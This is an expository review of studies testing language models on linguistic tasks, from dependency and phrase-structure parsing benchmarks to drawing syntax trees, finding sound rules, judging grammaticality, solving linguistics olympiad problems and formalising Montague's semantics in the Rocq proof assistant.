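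Even a low UAS may also overstate a model's parsing ability. In the example, a program that attached every word to the next one would get "is" and "in" right, for a UAS of 40%, without any knowledge of English. *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) compared open models with baselines that have no access to the sentence. Most of the models did not beat the best baseline. Only the newest and largest Llama models beat it in most languages, and their scores were still low.

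For phrase-structure trees, researchers compare the labelled phrases in the model's tree with those in the gold tree and calculate F1.

### Getting a tree out of a model

Afridi and colleagues use a typical prompt, which contains the sentence, a numbered list of its tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the permitted labels. The model has to return one entry per token in JSON, a structured text format, giving the token's number, form, part of speech, head and label. The head is the number of another token, except that exactly one token, the root, must have head 0.

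A language model may return a malformed parse by skipping a token, stopping before the end of the sentence, naming two roots, or creating a cycle. For example, if "Singapore" depends on "located" and "located" depends on "Singapore", neither word leads to the root, so the parse isn't a tree. A short program can find all these errors without a gold standard, so anyone who parses with a model should run one.

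With this format, such errors are now uncommon. Afridi and colleagues tested two models on 2,077 English sentences. Under every prompt, at least 99.7% of the answers had the requested format, and between 96.5% and 99.1% were proper trees. But LAS never exceeded 73.2%, so a well-formed tree is weak evidence of a correct one. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, produced its fewest proper trees with the prompt that gave it its highest LAS.

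Models perform less well when they have to divide the text into tokens themselves. Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026) tested this in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*. Arabic treebanks split off prepositions, pronouns and other elements written as part of a word. In a sample of 500 sentences, 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's tokenization errors were tokens that did not occur in the input, including the English words "standard" and "village".

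### English dependency trees

Prompted and fine-tuned models give such different results in English that a single figure for "LLM parsing" would be meaningless. The main test is the English Web Treebank, a UD treebank of online English with 12,544 training sentences. Afridi and colleagues only prompted their models, gpt-oss-120b from 2025 and Qwen2.5-72B from 2024. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) fine-tuned theirs on the training sentences. Every score in their paper, *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, comes from a fine-tuned model, though the title may suggest a prompting method.

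| System | Treebank version | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted, no examples | 2.17 | 75.1 | 64.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted, three chosen examples | 2.17 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted, no examples | 2.17 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted, three chosen examples | 2.17 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| Stanza, specialised parser | 2.17 | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned, one step | 2.15 | 93.3 | 91.4 |
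| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned, three steps | 2.15 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned, three steps | 2.15 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| UDPipe 2.0, specialised parser | 2.15 | 93.4 | 91.5 |
| Hexatagger, specialised parser | 2.15 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

The versions and scoring rules differ, so each model should be compared with the specialised parsers tested on the same version. The best prompted model scores about 15 points below Stanza, and the best fine-tuned model scores 2.6 points above UDPipe.

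Matsuda and colleagues asked for a plain table with one row per word. In the one-step version, the model fills in everything at once. In the three-step version, it writes the table three times, first with only the parts of speech, then adding the heads, and finally adding the labels. For "I'm just speculating now.", it first tags "speculating" as a verb, then makes it the root and attaches everything else to it, and finally labels "I" as the subject and "now" as an adverbial modifier. The extra steps raised GPT-4o-mini's LAS by about two points, presumably because it could refer to the parts of speech when it chose the heads. They also raised the share of tokens it reproduced, from 98.5% to 99.6%. Together, the outputs of all the fine-tuned models on the English test set contained three cycles and no tree with two roots.

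The large language models had higher labeled attachment scores (LAS) than UDPipe and Hexatagger in all 17 languages tested. But accuracy dropped in languages missing from the training data. A Gemma model trained on all 17 languages together scored 86.3% in Greek, 78.0% in Portuguese and 53.5% in Turkish.

The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the English test trees. Adding the test sentences to the training data raised LAS by 2.3 to 5.2 points, which makes wholesale memorization of heads and labels unlikely. The researchers do suspect that the models had seen the part-of-speech tags.

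Parsing accuracy depends a good deal on which examples the prompt includes. In Afridi and colleagues' best method, a separate trained tagger assigns parts of speech to the new sentence. A program then finds three training sentences of similar length with the most similar tags and adds their expert trees to the prompt. This beat choosing examples with a similar meaning by 1.9 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2.7 for Qwen. Using the same three examples for every sentence was worse still. Compared with giving no examples, giving one worked example and asking the model to reason before answering raised LAS by 5.3 points for gpt-oss-120b but lowered it by 1.2 for Qwen.

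These are older models, and gpt-oss-120b ran with its built-in reasoning turned off, so a current reasoning model would probably do better.

### Phrase-structure trees

The main phrase-structure results from prompting models come from Bai and colleagues, who first released their study in 2023 and later added models from 2024. They tested models on the Penn Treebank and scored every invalid tree as zero.

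| Model | F1, no examples | F1, five examples | F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 55.3 | 66.4 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.0 | 73.3 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.0 | 60.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0 | 62.1 | 96.0 |

The best specialised parser scored 96.4, slightly above the best fine-tuned model. Bai and colleagues also tested the same systems on text unlike the training data: dialogue, forum posts, legal texts, literature and reviews. On these, SEPar, a small specialised parser, averaged 87.2, while the fine-tuned Qwen model averaged 82.8.

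The models had far more trouble with brackets than with the JSON or tables used in the dependency studies. Without examples, Qwen2.5-72B produced an invalid tree for 42% of the Penn Treebank sentences. With five examples, it still put the three words "had been putting" into a slot meant for one word. In another sentence, it repeated the phrase "are not comfortable with themselves". Models also changed words, in one case "84" to "81".

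Scores depend heavily on whether invalid trees are counted. Without examples, Qwen's F1 was 72.6 on only its valid trees but 58.0 on all sentences. Standard scoring software skips invalid trees. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) points out that this can make a weak model look better than a strong one, because models tend to produce valid trees only for simple sentences.

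Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two steps in which a model checks for malformed brackets and changed words and returns feedback to the parsing model. This raised GPT-4's F1 from 73.3 to 78.6 when it was given five examples. When Bai and colleagues reran a three-stage prompting method by Tian, Xia and Song, it reached 80.0 on valid trees but 75.9 overall.

None of these models dates from 2026. Newer ones probably make fewer bracketing errors, but that is a guess based on the dependency results. A linguist who needs Penn Treebank trees should first test a current model on a few hundred gold-annotated sentences.

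### Arabic and nine African languages

Researchers have tested newer models on dependency parsing in Arabic and several African languages. Adel and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with a list of labels, annotation guidelines and, in one condition, ten Arabic training sentences chosen for similar spelling. When the models were given the correct tokens, adding the examples raised the labelled attachment score (LAS) from 72.8% to 85.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 78.3% to 88.2% for Gemini. CamelParser2.1, a specialised parser, scored 89.3%.

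A difference of one point is impressive for a model without special training, but Gemini still needed a treebank. Over the whole test, the program that chose the examples used 67% of the available annotated sentences. Gemini was also at least 1,000 times slower than the specialised tools, which are free.

AfriSUD is a harder test because models were trained on much less text in its nine languages: Hausa, Naija (Nigerian Pidgin), Wolof, Yorùbá, Efik, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Runyankore and isiXhosa. Native speakers annotated between 464 and 1,491 sentences in each language. Models received a sentence and its correct tokens, but no English translation and no gloss (the word-by-word explanation linguists usually print under an example). They had to supply the dictionary form, part of speech, head and label of every token. Buzaaba and colleagues ran the test with zero, one and five examples.

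The table shows LAS, with UAS in brackets for the two strongest systems. Stanza was trained on 70% of each treebank.

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no examples | Gemini 3.1 Pro, five examples | GPT-5.2, five examples | Stanza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efik | 37.7 | 41.9 (58.4) | 31.3 | 58.3 (68.8) |
| Hausa | 21.1 | 50.4 (68.6) | 44.9 | 81.3 (92.8) |
| isiXhosa | 28.9 | 41.9 (57.9) | 36.9 | 77.1 (82.6) |
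| Kinyarwanda | 28.5 | 50.3 (65.8) | 48.0 | 79.0 (86.6) |
| Naija | 47.7 | 61.8 (73.2) | 56.8 | 77.3 (82.5) |
| Runyankore | 63.4 | 69.6 (82.8) | 64.7 | 80.7 (86.7) |
| Swahili | 56.8 | 68.6 (83.7) | 66.6 | 84.6 (89.7) |
| Wolof | 54.9 | 77.4 (84.9) | 58.2 | 80.0 (85.2) |
| Yorùbá | 47.1 | 65.0 (77.5) | 58.0 | 79.2 (85.0) |

Gemini nearly matches Stanza in Wolof but scores 35 points lower in isiXhosa, even though Stanza was trained on only about 325 isiXhosa sentences. For a linguist who already has a few hundred annotated sentences, training a parser is the better option. Fine-tuning helps language models too. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller open model, averaged 58.0%, about the same as Gemini with five examples.

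Two annotators working independently agreed on head and label for 94.7% of tokens in Runyankore, 86.1% in Efik, 79.8% in Yorùbá and 76.0% in Kinyarwanda. Stanza's 79% in Yorùbá and Kinyarwanda is therefore about as high as we could reasonably expect, since annotators settled many of the gold labels only after discussion. In Efik, the annotators agreed with each other far more often than any model matched the gold standard, so the models' low scores there are not due to ambiguous sentences.

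### Unfamiliar conventions and wrong structures

The gap between UAS and LAS gives a first estimate of how many errors involve only the label. With five examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73.0% UAS and 59.2% LAS on AfriSUD, so about a third of its errors had the right head but the wrong label. The share was also about a third for Qwen's best English result and about a fifth for Gemini 3 Flash in Arabic.

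Many of these label errors seem to come from unfamiliarity with the annotation scheme. Without examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the correct head for 65% of the words that AfriSUD labels "comp:poss", a possessive relation, but never labeled them correctly, most often calling them objects. The model was unlikely to guess this label, which occurs mainly in Kinyarwanda, because the published prompt doesn't list the labels. Annotators also applied the shared scheme differently across languages. They used "udep", a label for unclear cases, for about 18.7% of Swahili tokens and no Yorùbá tokens.

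UAS doesn't isolate errors of structure, however, because guidelines determine heads as well. Buzaaba and colleagues treat Gemini's errors with auxiliaries as more structural, since it found the correct head for only 39% of auxiliary complements. In Yorùbá sentences with the focus marker "ni", for example, Gemini made the main verb the root instead of attaching it to "ni". But a model following UD would be expected to make the content verb the root, as with "located" in the first table. The prompt mentioned that auxiliaries may serve as heads in SUD, but that might not be enough for a model familiar with UD. Some of these errors may therefore be correct analyses under UD.

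GPT-5.2's average UAS on AfriSUD rose from 40.4% with no examples to 66.5% with five, and its LAS rose from 16.5% to 52.5%. Five sentences are too few to teach a model the grammar of Wolof or Hausa, but they can show which words the annotators treat as heads and what the labels look like, so most of the improvement probably came from learning these conventions. Afridi and colleagues note earlier work in which written parsing rules helped models given no examples but not models given a few, as one would expect if the rules and the examples conveyed the same information.

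But examples may give the model more than conventions. In Adel and colleagues' development tests, ten random examples raised the LAS of Qwen3, an open model, from 28.9% to 62.2%, and ten similar ones raised it to 74.0%. Ten examples chosen to be as different as possible raised it only to between 34% and 36%, so seeing the format was not enough. A similar sentence can contain the construction the model has to analyse, and the model may copy the answer.

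The two kinds of error are easiest to separate in the results of a specialised parser. More than a quarter of the inputs in the Arabic test set have several roots, but CamelParser2.0 always produced exactly one. Gemini 3 Flash beat it, with an LAS of 88.2% to 87.5%. When Adel and colleagues let the parser produce several roots, without retraining it, its LAS rose to 89.3%, higher than Gemini's. Its accuracy on words that weren't roots didn't change, so the whole improvement came from the convention for roots.

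Some head errors are harder to attribute to annotation conventions. Five examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's UAS by only about two points in isiXhosa and half a point in Efik. Conventions may still explain some of the isiXhosa errors. About one token in nine has a label for cleft constructions that is rare or absent in the other eight treebanks, and 46 of the 69 labels occur ten times or fewer, so five examples can't cover them. Efik has only 27 labels, so misreading seems the more likely explanation there.

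The large effect of fine-tuning in English doesn't show whether the models already knew the syntax and needed only the annotation conventions. They could have learned both during fine-tuning, as Stanza did from the same kind of data.

A better test would be to convert the model's output from UD to SUD and score it again. Any heads that become correct were wrong only by convention. For the remaining disagreements, a linguist could judge whether the model's tree is a possible analysis of the sentence. Matsuda and colleagues examined errors in Chinese this way and found that many occurred in sentences with several independent clauses and little to mark how they are connected. They concluded that a tree for such a sentence is not necessarily wrong if it differs from the gold standard, but they didn't count how many errors were of this kind.

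## Drawing trees, finding rules and formalising theories

Treebank annotators parse sentences by following guidelines that somebody else wrote. Theoretical linguists do the earlier work of finding the rule behind a set of forms, finding a structure that explains what a sentence can mean, and defending their analysis against rival ones. A model's attempts at this work are harder to score than its parses, because two good analyses may differ and a right answer may come with a bad explanation.

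### Trees for new sentences

*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, 2023) tested models on 120 problems of this kind. Ninety were new English sentences, 30 for each of three tasks, and the other 30 were word lists from invented languages. The 2025 version of the paper tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Three linguistics graduate students marked each part of each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

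The first task was ambiguity. The models had to say whether a sentence was ambiguous and draw a tree for each reading, using X-bar theory, a widely taught system in which every phrase has a head word at its core. One of the sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out." Both of its readings contain a small clause, which joins a subject to a predicate without a tensed verb, like "him gone" in "I want him gone". In brackets, the two structures are roughly these:

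1. Eliza [wanted [[her cast] [out]]]
2. Eliza [wanted [[her] [cast out]]]

In the first structure, "her" is a possessive and "cast" is a noun, so Eliza wants somebody's plaster cast to be out. In the second, "her" is a pronoun and "cast out" is a verb phrase, so Eliza wants some woman expelled. "Cast" could also mean the actors in a play, but this wouldn't change the first tree, because the ambiguity is in the word's meaning rather than the structure.

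All four models answered that the sentence was ambiguous, but only o1 drew both structures. GPT-3.5 labeled "her cast" or "her cast out" as a noun phrase in both of its trees. GPT-4 used labels that belong to no standard theory and omitted the verb "cast" from one tree. Llama labeled "Eliza wanted" as a verb. Even o1's answer was correct only if judged leniently, since it called "out" an adjective and described "her" in the second reading as the object of "wanted", whereas Beguš and colleagues analyze it as the subject of the small clause.

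The second task was recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same type. The third was movement, in which a phrase appears in one position but belongs in another. In "When do you think she will arrive?", "when" asks about the arriving, so a tree should have a trace (written *t*) after "arrive" to mark where "when" came from. o1 put the trace there and added the intermediate stop between "think" and "she" that many syntacticians assume. GPT-4 attached an extra "think she" to the end of the sentence, and Llama's tree scrambled the word order.

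| Task | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | at most 33% | 63% |
| Tree showing recursion | about 36% | 87% |
| Tree showing movement | 20% to 27% | 93% |
| Stating where a sound rule applies | under 14% | 63% |

The models also did very well when they only had to say whether a sentence was ambiguous or recursive, but those scores mean little because every sentence tested for ambiguity was ambiguous and every sentence tested for recursion was recursive. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Only o1 missed any of the recursive sentences, and it missed three.

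The tree scores are more informative, though a linguist shouldn't expect to use 93% of o1's movement trees without corrections. Beguš and colleagues told the graders to consider only the skill being tested, so a tree with "when" in the right places earned full marks even if something else in it was wrong.

Center embedding was the hardest kind of recursion in the test. o1 had to add another layer to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". It expanded the subject to "the worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed", which is hard to read but correct. Nietzsche admired the philosopher, the philosopher wrote the prose, and the prose expressed the worldview.

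Another of o1's answers, which appears in Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human Expert*, is less convincing. The model expanded the phrase "the astronomy the ancients we revere studied" in the original sentence to "the astronomy the ancients we revere who lived in lands we cherish studied". The result is grammatical, but the brackets printed with it put "who lived in lands we cherish" inside "we revere". The two clauses should be side by side because both describe the ancients, so the center embedding is no deeper than before.

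The magazine's headline also goes beyond the evidence, because no human expert took the test; the graduate students only graded it. David Mortensen, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that the results seemed to invalidate claims that language models are "not really doing language". The results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only imitate sentences it has seen. Researchers could easily compare o1 with a second-year syntax student by giving the student the same 90 sentences.

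### Sound rules in invented languages

The 30 word lists tested phonology, the study of how a language organizes its sounds. Each list had 40 made-up words that followed one rule, and the models had to find it. One list included these words:

affo, uvvilis, pozzija, amessi, hao, ahtapo, kurx

The rule concerns fricatives, the consonants such as *f*, *v*, *s*, *z* and *h* that let air through a narrow gap. Between two vowels they are double, as in "affo" and "amessi". At the start of a word ("hao"), before a consonant ("ahtapo") or after one ("kurx"), they are single. Phonologists write such a rule as

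fricative → long / V _ V

which reads "a fricative becomes long between two vowels". The part before the slash names the sound that changes and what it changes into, and the part after the slash gives the environment, with a blank where the sound goes.

Only o1 got this rule right. GPT-4's rule correctly doubled fricatives, but only before unstressed vowels, and nothing in the data indicates stress. Llama's rule doubled them before any vowel, which "hao" contradicts. GPT-3.5 produced seven unrelated rules.

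The prompt listed the single and double sounds to examine, which revealed much of the first part of the rule. GPT-4, Llama and o1 all scored about 68% on that part. A solver has to infer the environment from the words, and o1 identified it correctly on 19 of the 30 lists.

Because Beguš and colleagues invented the words, o1 could not have looked up the answers. It could still have relied on how common each rule is in the world's languages, so they also included some rules that are rare or unattested. The doubling of fricatives between vowels is one of these, and o1 also found a rule that voices consonants at the ends of words, where languages much more often remove voicing.

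Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 did better because it writes out intermediate steps. Their comparison can't establish this, because o1 differs from the other models in many other ways.

### Sentences with something wrong in them

All the English sentences in that study were well formed. A model that treats any input as meaningful and assigns it the most sensible structure would do well on them, but would be bad at identifying sentences that have no structure at all.

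Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) included many sentences of that second kind in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. The team overlaps with the one behind the dispute over 80 sentences. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small o3-mini model at its highest reasoning setting, first in the chat interface and then three more times through the programming interface, with similar results.

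Several of the prompts build on "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow". It means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Murphy and colleagues replaced the word with an invented one, "glart", which could be a noun for an alien creature or a verb meaning "please", and added one word too many, producing "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts." The model accepted it. It also accepted a version with three extra words and drew a tree that didn't match the string. The criticism is fair here, because the first five words already form a complete sentence and a further plural noun has nothing to attach to, unless one allows compounds like "dogs dogs".

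The model also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have." The sentence doesn't make sense, because "than I have" gives no number to compare with the number of athletes. Linguists call such sentences comparative illusions because people also tend to accept them at first. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no people, so their result doesn't show that the model differs from a typical speaker. It does show that the model missed a problem that a linguist would be expected to catch on reflection.

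"The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" raises the same problem. The hospital had hired the nurse and the doctor met John, but the sentence has no verb for the nurse. A complete version would be "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired knew met John." The model labelled the incomplete sentence grammatical, and when asked for a tree, it added an extra "met". But native speakers scored slightly below chance on the center-embedded sentences in the earlier dispute, one of which was also missing a verb.

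An invented word is a serious error for a linguist who wants a tree, whether or not people make the same mistake, because the tree is then an analysis of a different sentence. A simple automatic check, like those for treebank parses, would have caught the invented word, as well as the "cast" that GPT-4 left out and the "think she" that it added.

Other prompts asked for ungrammatical sentences. The first asked for a complex one "with no room for ambiguity", and the model wrote a surreal but grammatical sentence. Later it offered "The pair of scholars debate their thesis in a hurried conference" and explained that "pair" requires "debates". Murphy and colleagues correctly note that English allows a plural verb here.

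Another answer that Murphy and colleagues count as a failure deserved at least partial credit. When asked to break any syntactic rule, the model gave "Who did who see?", which they consider grammatical. Syntacticians have marked questions of this form as ungrammatical since the 1970s. When a sentence contains two question words, the one in subject position normally has to come first, so "Who saw what?" is fine and "What did who see?" is not. A listener can say "Who did who see?" to have a misheard question repeated, but as an ordinary question it is a textbook violation of this rule.

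Some of the remaining prompts may have no good answer. One asked for ten sentences that each break two rules of grammar, where the two violations together make the sentence acceptable. Murphy and colleagues call this difficult and give no example. Another asked for a paradox more sophisticated than any existing one, a request they concede is perhaps unfair.

### Checking the critics' answer key

In the part of the study closest to a linguist's daily work, the model had to judge and explain 16 sentences. Murphy and colleagues label the first 11 ungrammatical, and the model rejected all of them, including "Mike tries will win" and "Kim expects Saul to like herself". They label the other five grammatical, but the model rejected three of these.

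Most of the five concern the binding of words like "himself" and "each other". The table compares the model's verdicts with those of the standard binding theory that Noam Chomsky set out in 1981. The last sentence began with "We think that".

| Sentence | Model | Standard binding theory |
|---|---|---|
| John likes Mary's picture of himself | ungrammatical | ungrammatical |
| John likes Mary's picture of herself | grammatical | grammatical |
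| Jimmy expected Saul to win himself | grammatical | grammatical |
| Jimmy expected himself to win Saul | ungrammatical | grammatical |
| … they expected that pictures of each other would be in the room | ungrammatical | grammatical |

The first label is the weak one. In Chomsky's theory, "himself" needs an antecedent within the smallest clause or noun phrase that contains both it and a subject. "Mary's" is the subject of "Mary's picture of himself", so the antecedent would have to be Mary, and the gender is wrong. The model explained that John is "too far removed" from "himself", which is roughly the textbook answer. Some speakers accept the sentence, and linguists have argued for decades about reflexives inside phrases like "picture of himself". The label may be correct for those speakers' English, but the model's answer is poor evidence that it lacks the principles of binding theory, since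 it follows the best-known version of them.

Murphy and colleagues also reject the model's explanation of the third sentence, which was that Saul would win on his own. In their reading, Saul wins a prize such as a painting of himself. That reading is possible, but most readers would surely think of the model's first.

The last two errors are real. "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" is grammatical. Its meaning is odd, since Saul has to be the prize, but a linguist has to distinguish odd meaning from bad grammar. In the final sentence, "each other" can refer to "they", and Chomsky's theory was meant to allow sentences of this type.

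With the published labels, the model was right on 13 of the 16 sentences, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. Rejecting every sentence would have given 11 correct answers. If the label on "picture of himself" is changed, the model was right on 14, and kappa is 0.60. A test this sensitive to one debatable label can't support a conclusion about fundamental principles of language, though it can suggest where to look.

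The model did badly on degrees of acceptability. Murphy and colleagues had it sort 24 sentences into four levels, and it placed only one of the ten partly acceptable sentences at that level. It put 15 sentences in the top group, including some that its own comments described as odd. It accepted, for example, "The salmon was fast and delicious", which is odd because "fast" describes the live fish and "delicious" the cooked one. The answer key again came from marks in published articles rather than speakers' ratings. Although Catasso's German study did have speakers' ratings, its models also tended to use the ends of the scale.

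The model's age also matters. Murphy and colleagues describe o3-mini-high as OpenAI's most sophisticated reasoning model. It was a small model from January 2025, and GPT-5 was already available when their article appeared that December. The "glart" strings and the missing verb are worth trying on a current model, since both tests take only a few minutes.

### Olympiad problems and how to block recall

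Linguistics olympiad problems avoid the trouble with disputed labels because they normally have one solution. In these competitions, school students receive words or sentences from a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out the rules and apply them to new examples. The problems are self-contained and resemble the first weeks of work on an undescribed language, except that somebody has chosen the data so that the answer can be found.

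However, a model may already know the language. To address this, *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,133 questions covering more than 90 languages, most of which have few resources. It also compares each model's score with its score when the data needed to solve the problem are missing. A model must have recalled or guessed any answer it gets right without the data.

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) disguised the languages in 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. They replaced the letters of the foreign words with other letters, so that knowledge of the real language would not help. They couldn't choose the replacements at random, because the solution often depends on how sounds are related.

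In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word it attaches to determines which one appears. The suffix is *-sız* after *a* or *ı*, *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, and *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*.

Khouja and colleagues produced up to six disguised versions of each problem by substituting letters. They wrote a separate set of permitted substitutions for each problem, because the wrong substitution can destroy a relation between sounds. In Turkish, for example, "ev" means "house" and "evsiz" means "homeless". Replacing *e* with *ö*, *i* with *ü*, *v* with *k*, *s* with *m* and *z* with *t* gives "ök" and "ökmüt". These words are no longer recognizable as Turkish, but the vowel in the suffix still harmonizes with the vowel in the noun. If *i* became *ı* instead, the result would be "ökmıt", and the vowels would no longer harmonize.

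They gave no credit for nearly right answers, and an example from Ulwa shows why. "Kahma" means "iguana", and "your iguana", said to several people, is "kahmanama", with "mana" inserted in the middle. Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which has most of the right letters, but the model had not found the rule.

The best scores were about 59% on the original problems and 48%, by GPT-5, on the disguised ones. GPT-5 scored 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. Its score fell to 29% when a question counted only if the model solved it in every disguised version, so even a correct solution often depended on how the words were spelled.

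Khouja and colleagues also ran the same models with more and less reasoning, which gives cleaner evidence of its effect than the o1 results do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the disguised problems with written-out reasoning and 30% without. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% on its high reasoning setting and 13% on its low one.

Part of the 11-point drop probably occurred because the models could no longer use what they already knew of the languages. The drops were largest for languages with many speakers, such as Japanese, Finnish and Italian, and GPT-4o could answer some Welsh questions without any data by translating. But disguised words are also harder to work with. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a disguised problem, and scores were 5.7 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. Reasoning models lost about the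 same amount on those six problems, so for them, at least, much of the drop may have nothing to do with recall.

### A jury grades the explanations

The safest way to prevent a model from recalling answers is to test it on problems written after it was trained. The International Linguistics Olympiad writes five new problems each year for its individual contest. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx (2025) tested GPT-5 Pro on the 2025 problems, and it fell short of gold.

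A year later, the organizers let models take part before the problems were public. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Members of the official jury graded five systems with the same marking schemes they used for students, without knowing which system had written which solution. The schemes award points for the answers and, separately, for each rule the solver explains. The table compares the jury's marks with an automatic score based only on the answers, which gives partial credit for matching letters.

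| System | Jury | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Winning entry in a contest for small models | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| Another entry in that contest | 2.5 | 14.6 |

The lowest gold-medal score was 70.0 points. Opus would have come fourth among 255 contestants, and Gemini would have won silver. The open models would have finished in the bottom half, even with the best of their four answers chosen for each question.

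The two scales rank the systems in the same order, but the automatic one doesn't show how bad the weak solutions were, because an answer can earn credit just by sharing letters with the right one. In its answer on Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, the winning small model wrote that the "th" in one verb marks the subject and that a whole other word marks the object, which explains nothing. Linguists need the explanation, so the jury's marks are the better measure.

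They also revealed weaknesses in the strong solutions. Yélî Dnye, another language of Papua New Guinea, forms some of its color terms by doubling the word for an object. Gemini's first explanations derived the object words from the color terms instead, but it gave the correct rule when later asked directly how color terms are formed. In Komnzo, Gemini invented a sound change to justify a verb stem that it had divided in the wrong place. None of the models isolated the element *-a-* that appears in Komnzo verbs about the less recent past, though some students did.

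The jury's general impression was that students build one compact analysis for a whole problem, while models reason question by question. The prompt encouraged the models to do this by asking for a separate explanation with each question. A linguist who uses a model for such work should ask for a single set of rules that covers all the data, then check every form against it.

Although the problems were new, the models could already have known something about the languages, since all five have Wikipedia articles and published descriptions. Sánchez and colleagues therefore removed the language names and background facts from the problems and retested seven models. On the automatic score, Opus lost 3.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 7.4. None of these changes was statistically clear. Sánchez and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge does not help much. The results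 fit that conclusion, but the margin of error for Opus is wide, running from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of 10. Knowing the language's name probably helped a little in Yélî Dnye, where the models lost 5.8 points on average and the margin excludes zero. The models could also have recognised the languages from the words in the problems, which were not removed. In a multiple-choice test, Opus picked out real words of the problem languages 52.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 75%, when guessing would give 25%.

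Earlier studies found that even the best models did poorly on such problems, but the strongest proprietary ones no longer do. A medal doesn't show whether they could do as well with field notes, where nobody has removed the irrelevant forms or guaranteed that a solution exists.

### Theories that a computer can check

Semanticists have long written their theories as logical systems. A sufficiently explicit system can be encoded in a proof assistant, a program where users state definitions and theorems and write proofs. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows. Mathematicians use two proof assistants, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, on a large scale.

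*Formalizing Formal Semantics* (Chatzikyriakidis and Talman, 2026) presents the Formal Atlas, a collection of semantic theories in Rocq. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 helped formulate definitions, search for existing ones, and construct and repair proofs. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman did not measure how much time this saved, but they think a single developer would have struggled to build the Atlas unaided. In November 2026 it had 230 entries on published work, 43 of which linked to Rocq files.

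The main case is a paper by Richard Montague from 1973, which treats a fragment of English as a formal language. Seventeen rules build sentences, and 17 more translate them into a logic whose formulas are true or false at a given world and time. One of Montague's famous puzzles is why the following argument fails:

The temperature is ninety. The temperature rises. Therefore, ninety rises.

Montague treats "the temperature" as standing for a function from times to values. "Is" compares the values at the present moment, while "rises" looks at the whole function. Suppose the temperature has value *a* now and *b* a moment later, and ninety has value *a* at both times. The two have the same value now, so the first premise is true. But they are different functions, so the temperature can rise while ninety does not. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman proved in Rocq that this situation makes the premises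 true and the conclusion false. Their proof starts from the English sentences and also shows that the situation satisfies the restrictions on word meanings they had implemented from Montague's paper.

Their first encoding of the paper contained two mistakes, and Rocq accepted the proofs anyway. One mistake concerned "necessarily". Montague's rule quantifies over all worlds and all times:

"necessarily φ" is true at world *w* and time *t* if φ is true at every world *w′* and every time *t′*.

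The encoded rule left the time fixed:

"necessarily φ" is true at world *w* and time *t* if φ is true at every world *w′* at that same time *t*.

If "The sun is up" is true at noon in every world and false at midnight, the encoded rule makes "Necessarily, the sun is up" true at noon. Montague's rule makes it false, because "The sun is up" is false at midnight. Yet many theorems hold under both rules. For instance, whatever is necessary is true, because "every world" includes the actual one and "every time" includes the present. A proof of that theorem passes with either definition, so passing Rocq's check doesn't show which one Montague wrote.

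The other mistake was in the type of verb phrases. Applying a verb phrase to a subject gives a truth value in Montague's system, but in the encoding it gave a function from worlds and times to truth values. Sentences therefore needed an extra operator to turn that function back into a truth value. This operator made the types consistent again, so the error produced no contradiction that Rocq could detect.

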